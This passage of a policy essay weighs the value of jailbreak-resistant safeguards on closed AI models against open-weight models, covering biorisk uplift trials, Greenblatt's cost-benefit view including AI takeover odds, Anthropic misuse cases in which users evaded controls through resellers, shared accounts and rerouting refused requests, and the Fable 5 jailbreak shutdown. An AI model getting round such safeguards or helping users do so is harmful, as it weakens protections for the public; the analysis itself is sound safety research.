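A lag of four months prevents 2,000 deaths, and a lag of eight months prevents 4,000. The total is the same whether the models improve suddenly or over several years, because the lag delays the whole increase in danger by the same amount. These deaths are prevented only once, whereas closed safeguards would prevent about 6,000 a year if open models never caught up. The lag would prevent more deaths in the same way with each later increase in danger, such as help with designing new weapons. On these assumptions, the critics are right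 that open models destroy most of the value of closed safeguards, but some of it remains.

An attacker could also use more than one model, putting openly dangerous questions to a weak open model and difficult but innocent-looking ones to a strong closed model. The closed model would then still help the attacker, contrary to the idea that attackers simply switch to open models. But resistance to jailbreaks wouldn't prevent this, since the closed model never receives a question it should refuse. The developer would have to recognise the project from a pattern of harmless requests.

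Another answer is to make open models less dangerous before release. A developer can filter documents on virology, or on its hazardous parts, out of the training data. This protection is more durable than refusal training because fine-tuning can easily remove a refusal but can't add knowledge the model never learned unless the attacker supplies it. However, a capable model can still read a scientific paper that the user gives it, and an attacker with the right documents can train the model on them. Filtering out too much biology would also make the model less useful to doctors and researchers. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and AE Studio on modular training as another promising approach to safer open models.

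If open developers adopted such measures, p_o would stop following p_u so closely in biology, and safeguards on closed models would regain much of their value. Regulation could have the same effect. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and says he has never sought a ban on open weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. Either plan would need cooperation from China, whose companies release many of the leading open models, and a single capable developer that didn't take part could undo much of the benefit.

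If a model helps someone kill thousands of people, its developer can't excuse itself by pointing out that another company's model would have helped too. Otherwise, several careless companies could each cite the others, and none would have to improve. This is a good reason to require basic safeguards of every developer, but how much one company should spend on making strong safeguards stronger still depends on how many attackers the improvements would stop.

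### Greenblatt's objection

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, accepts that open-weight models could cause many deaths but still doubts that robustness deserves priority. In mid-2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, he thought open models could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimated that releasing them would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with a world in which nobody released such models and closed ones had good safeguards. Because the comparison assumes that closed safeguards work, his figure also roughly measures how much they could achieve if open models didn't undercut them.

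Greenblatt's arithmetic falls short of 100,000 deaths a year. He puts the added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 at somewhat more than 0.1% a year and its death toll at about 30 million, which gives somewhat more than 30,000 deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an added chance of about 0.33% or an average death toll of 100 million. Greenblatt says that a few possible pandemics would be far deadlier than most and that one attack might inspire others, which could account for some of the difference. Righetti's central figures imply an increase of only 12,000 deaths a year, although his range extends well above 100,000.

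Greenblatt nevertheless thinks the benefits of such models probably outweigh these deaths. Open weights let researchers outside AI companies study a model's internals and retrain it freely, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He puts the chance that AI systems will eventually seize control from humanity at roughly 30%, and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of people on average across the possible outcomes, or about 1.6 billion of the 8 billion alive today. Reducing that expected toll by one part in 16,000 would offset 100,000 deaths, so his conclusion depends much more on whether open models reduce the risk of takeover than on the exact toll from bioterrorism.

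The benefit of open weights to safety research is hard to establish. One critic replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones. If so, developers could release only small models, which become dangerous later than large ones, and keep most of the research benefit. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain but expected researchers to use larger models over time. He also acknowledged that open weights could help outsiders make AI more capable, which he considers probably harmful. He doesn't campaign for releasing these models, and he thinks their developers should at least filter out virology data and support better DNA screening.

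He expects open release to become harmful on balance once models can significantly speed up AI research, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. He also thinks it would probably be harmful once models can significantly speed up research into new biological weapons. Open models have improved a great deal since he wrote, so his verdict on 2025 models may not hold for current ones.

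In a separate discussion, about whether Anthropic should switch off a feature that makes jailbreaks easier, Greenblatt argued that AI companies generally shouldn't put jailbreak robustness ahead of other concerns, except as practice for future problems. He doubts that companies will make the much larger sacrifices needed to behave responsibly when humanity's survival is at stake, so he is less interested in holding them to that standard on smaller dangers, especially if doing so takes effort away from the larger ones. He accepted that, by ordinary standards, the benefits of combining robust safeguards with unrestricted access for researchers probably outweigh the drawbacks.

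It is unclear how much effort jailbreak defences take away from other work. Anthropic's 2026 classifiers need very little extra computation, so the main drawbacks are probably the skilled staff time they take and the inconvenience to legitimate users. Companies could reduce the inconvenience by giving vetted researchers a model without the safeguards, as Greenblatt suggests. The staff time is a real loss if those people would otherwise work on preventing AI takeover, but a much smaller one if they would otherwise work on the company's next product.

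## What trials, recorded misuse and the Fable 5 shutdown show

Both sides of this dispute need to know how much a model without safeguards would help an attacker. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by giving some people a language model and others only the internet, then comparing how well the two groups plan an attack or do laboratory work.

### Planning on paper

RAND, an American research institute, published one of the earliest such exercises in 2024. Thirty-six people, from novices to experts, planned hypothetical biological attacks. Those with a language model did not produce significantly better plans than those with the internet alone. The models, now about three years old, were public versions that refused some questions, so the result reflects their safeguards as well as their knowledge.

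Anthropic got a different result with a similar design. According to its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those given Claude 4 models without safeguards scored much higher than the internet-only group and made far fewer critical errors. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the uplift as 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4.

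In April 2026 Anthropic reported a harder test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it doesn't offer to the general public. Biologists with PhDs had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Twelve people using Mythos Preview without safeguards averaged 4.3 critical failures, significantly better than six people who had only the internet. Nobody produced a complete protocol. Results from groups this small are unsteady. People with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 failures, more than the 5.6 averaged by people with the older Opus 4.5 in an earlier trial under slightly different conditions.

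In June Anthropic had five teams plan a catastrophic biological attack using Mythos 5, the model underlying Fable 5. Each team had a PhD biologist, an operational expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but less in acquiring and producing the agent. Graders found critical gaps in every plan. No team worked without the model for comparison, so the uplift is the teams' own estimate. In a separate, defensive exercise on a crop disease, two of three teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 outscored all three teams that included specialists. Anthropic considers this its strongest sign that a model might replace scarce experts, but six teams are too few to be sure.

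Before releasing its Beam model, the American AI company Reflection compared novices planning with Beam against novices planning with Kimi K3, an existing Chinese model (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). Kimi K3 is a more demanding baseline than the internet, and this is the kind of comparison needed to assess marginal risk, but the trial was too small to give a statistically significant result.

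### In the laboratory

The largest laboratory trial so far found no significant uplift. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, for which the research group Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half had only the internet, while the rest also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

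Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 with the internet but no AI (6.6%). But the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69% of them grew cells successfully, against 55% of the internet group. When the researchers pooled the data from all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% range of 0.69 to 2.35.

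If the estimate of 1.32 held for a real project, and attackers had only the internet to fall back on, a perfect defence would have prevented about a quarter of successful attempts (1 − 1/1.32). At the top of the range, it would have prevented 57%. Righetti's scenario, in which a capable AI coach raises the share of science graduates able to make a virus elevenfold, is far outside this range. The models of mid-2025 evidently did not provide that much help, at least to beginners.

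The trial can't rule out a smaller effect that would still matter. So few people finished that a trial of this size would have detected a doubling of the odds of success from AI only about 36% of the time. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish. Active Site also supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and it split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them.

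The trial is also weak evidence about current models. In a post for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's researchers notes that companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. He proposes a new trial roughly every six months. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of comparable size on a model from 2026, though Reflection says it has begun work on trials for its more capable models. He also argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because good classifiers take months to develop. That argument supports Anthropic's precaution in 2025, even though the trial suggests the danger from novices was smaller than many experts had thought.

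Two earlier laboratory pilots were much too small to be conclusive. Anthropic saw no uplift among eight people in 2024, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done such work. Each group had about five people, and the results tended to favour those using AI.

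### Why written tests overstate the danger

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that AI greatly improved novices' performance on written and computer tasks. The 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken. The models were from the same period as those in Active Site's laboratory study, so the difference in results probably comes from the kind of work involved. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, also suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

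OpenAI's o3, which had beaten most virologists on a written troubleshooting test, was one of the models available in Active Site's laboratory. The questions on a written test are already precise and in technical language, whereas a novice at the bench has to notice what went wrong, describe it, and judge whether the answer makes sense. Hong and colleagues read the chat logs and found that the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for one of the core tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Mythos 5's score of 56% on a virology test where experts average 22% is therefore good evidence of its knowledge, but not of what a beginner could make with the model's help.

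This gap may narrow. Zhang and colleagues found that the models alone often did better than novices using them, so people could gain a lot just by learning to use them well. Automation could also replace some of the manual skill. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), researchers had an OpenAI model write a protocol that a laboratory robot used to assemble DNA.

Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty getting information with possible weapons uses, despite the models' safeguards. Only 11% used Claude Opus 4, the only Claude model in the study with ASL-3 protections, so the figure is not a fair test of those protections. It does suggest that a novice could get a lot of useful biology information from most mid-2025 models without a jailbreak.

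### Who has misused Claude for biology

The people Anthropic has caught seem to have more scientific expertise than the novices in these trials. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) includes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. Anthropic withheld their names and countries, and doesn't claim that any of them intended harm.

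| Research | How users hid or evaded controls | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|
| Making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and escape immunity | A reseller platform disguised where its users were | Blocked work on a grant application |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | US servers and an anonymous email account | Confined the work to weak models |
| How relatives of smallpox disable immune defences | An account shared by more than a dozen customers | Allowed Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application |
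| Designing molecules based on animal venoms | Access from an unsupported region | Mostly allowed it |
| Redesigning toxins for a national programme | Deliberately vague progress reports | Mostly allowed it |

Nearly all of this research could lead to medicines or vaccines as well as weapons. The venom project was a search for new painkillers, and the smallpox-related work was a search for changes that would weaken a virus. A safeguard classifier can't reliably identify a scientist's purpose, and Anthropic built its classifiers mainly to keep novices away from known weapons. The company concludes that it should offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to vetted users.

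Anthropic describes no universal jailbreak in any of the five cases. When the classifiers blocked the chikungunya application, the platform's developer routed refused requests to other companies' models. The operator returned within days of a ban, and Claude later helped edit some of the research. The bird-flu researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic estimates gave mostly clerical help. These two cases support both sides, because strong classifiers kept the users from the most helpful models, but the users kept working with other models, as critics of closed safeguards would expect. In the other three cases, better resistance to jailbreaks would have changed little, because the classifiers were not meant to stop most of the work.

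These cases don't show that future attackers will mostly be scientists with state support, because Anthropic chose its most notable cases and one of its searches looked specifically at activity linked to adversarial states. That search found about 35 research efforts in 30 days, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic's records also leave out misuse of open-weight models, and some Claude customers use services that don't retain their data. An attacker with a good jailbreak might be the hardest to notice, since the jailbreak is supposed to get past the systems that flag misuse.

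The biological cases involved no Fable or Mythos model, but this is weak evidence of how well Fable 5's safeguards work. In four of the five cases, Anthropic discovered or banned the users in May 2026, before Fable 5 was publicly available.

The same report has new evidence on distillation. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to Alibaba. Anthropic's own research found that distillation can pass on dangerous biological and hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, so biology safeguards alone would not prevent this transfer.

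These records cover preparation and research, not attacks. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, makes nine falsifiable predictions about how a first attack might happen. It considers mistakes by governments and model distributors as well as developers. That wider scope is sensible because altered open-weight models can spread easily.

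### The Fable 5 shutdown

In June 2026 a jailbreak contributed to the shutdown of Fable 5, a leading model, but it concerned software flaws and, by Anthropic's account, was far from universal. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 and Mythos 5 to selected partners the same day. The two share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. Amazon researchers then reported a way to get past those safeguards and have Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

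On June 12, the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

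Anthropic argued from the start that the jailbreak was narrow. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company later reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write code to exploit one of them. If so, the shutdown took away nothing an attacker needed for these flaws, since anyone could still download Kimi K2.7.

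The government's reasons are less clear. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no details. eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon researchers had raised the issue with US officials, and CyberScoop reports that Amazon's claim to have jailbroken Fable's cybersecurity capabilities alarmed the Trump administration. The alarm is understandable, because Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5's safeguards keep those abilities from the public.

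Neither side's position is entirely convincing. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a large commercial interest in the answer. Weaker models also found the flaws in Amazon's report, which shows that those flaws were easy to find, but not that the same method would have failed on harder ones. Anthropic says the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and that testers at the Commerce Department agreed its safeguards were extremely strong. The government's nationality rule was an odd response to a jailbreak, because if Anthropic had been able to enforce it, Americans could have kept using the supposedly unsafe model. Anthropic also objected that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases, since every safeguard in use has some narrow weakness.

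### Rating a jailbreak's severity

Part of the trouble was that companies and officials had no agreed way to tell a serious jailbreak from a trivial one. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Fortune (2026) reports that it also promised to let federal authorities test frontier models before release. The draft, which covers only cybersecurity, has four criteria:

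- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works for
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort it takes to turn the method into a working attack
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could get hold of the method

According to Anthropic, the scores add up to one of five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the result if the formula seems to understate the danger, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is automatically rated level 0, however broad it is.

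Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had helped someone find the flaw before any other tool could. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

This rule incorporates much of the critics' argument about open-weight models. Breadth, which makes a jailbreak universal, counts only if there is some capability gain, so even a universal jailbreak would score zero if a free model could already do everything the jailbreak unlocked. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method's capability gain was at or near zero.

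The scale would need changes to be used for biology. Its highest score for capability gain goes to jailbreaks that give expert-level results or significantly speed up experts, whereas ASL-3 mainly concerns help for people with only basic training. Breadth might also deserve more weight, since a single software flaw can be enough for an attack but a biological project requires many correct answers. The scale uses discoverability to rate how soon a jailbreak becomes a real-world problem. But if a weapon takes months to make, a secret jailbreak could be as dangerous as a published one, because the developer has less chance of finding and fixing it in time.

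The Fable 5 case shows that a company can withdraw a closed model within hours and repair its safeguards within weeks, which nobody can do with an open-weight model. It also shows that a government may act on a narrow jailbreak without publishing its evidence. Both points apply to biology as well as software. But Kimi K2.7's ability to find some simple software flaws doesn't mean it could coach a novice through virology as well as Fable 5 could.

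Anthropic checked the claim about software in less than three weeks, because it could give each model the same code and see what each one found. An equivalent laboratory trial in biology would probably take far longer. Active Site's trial, which compared AI only with the internet, cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year.
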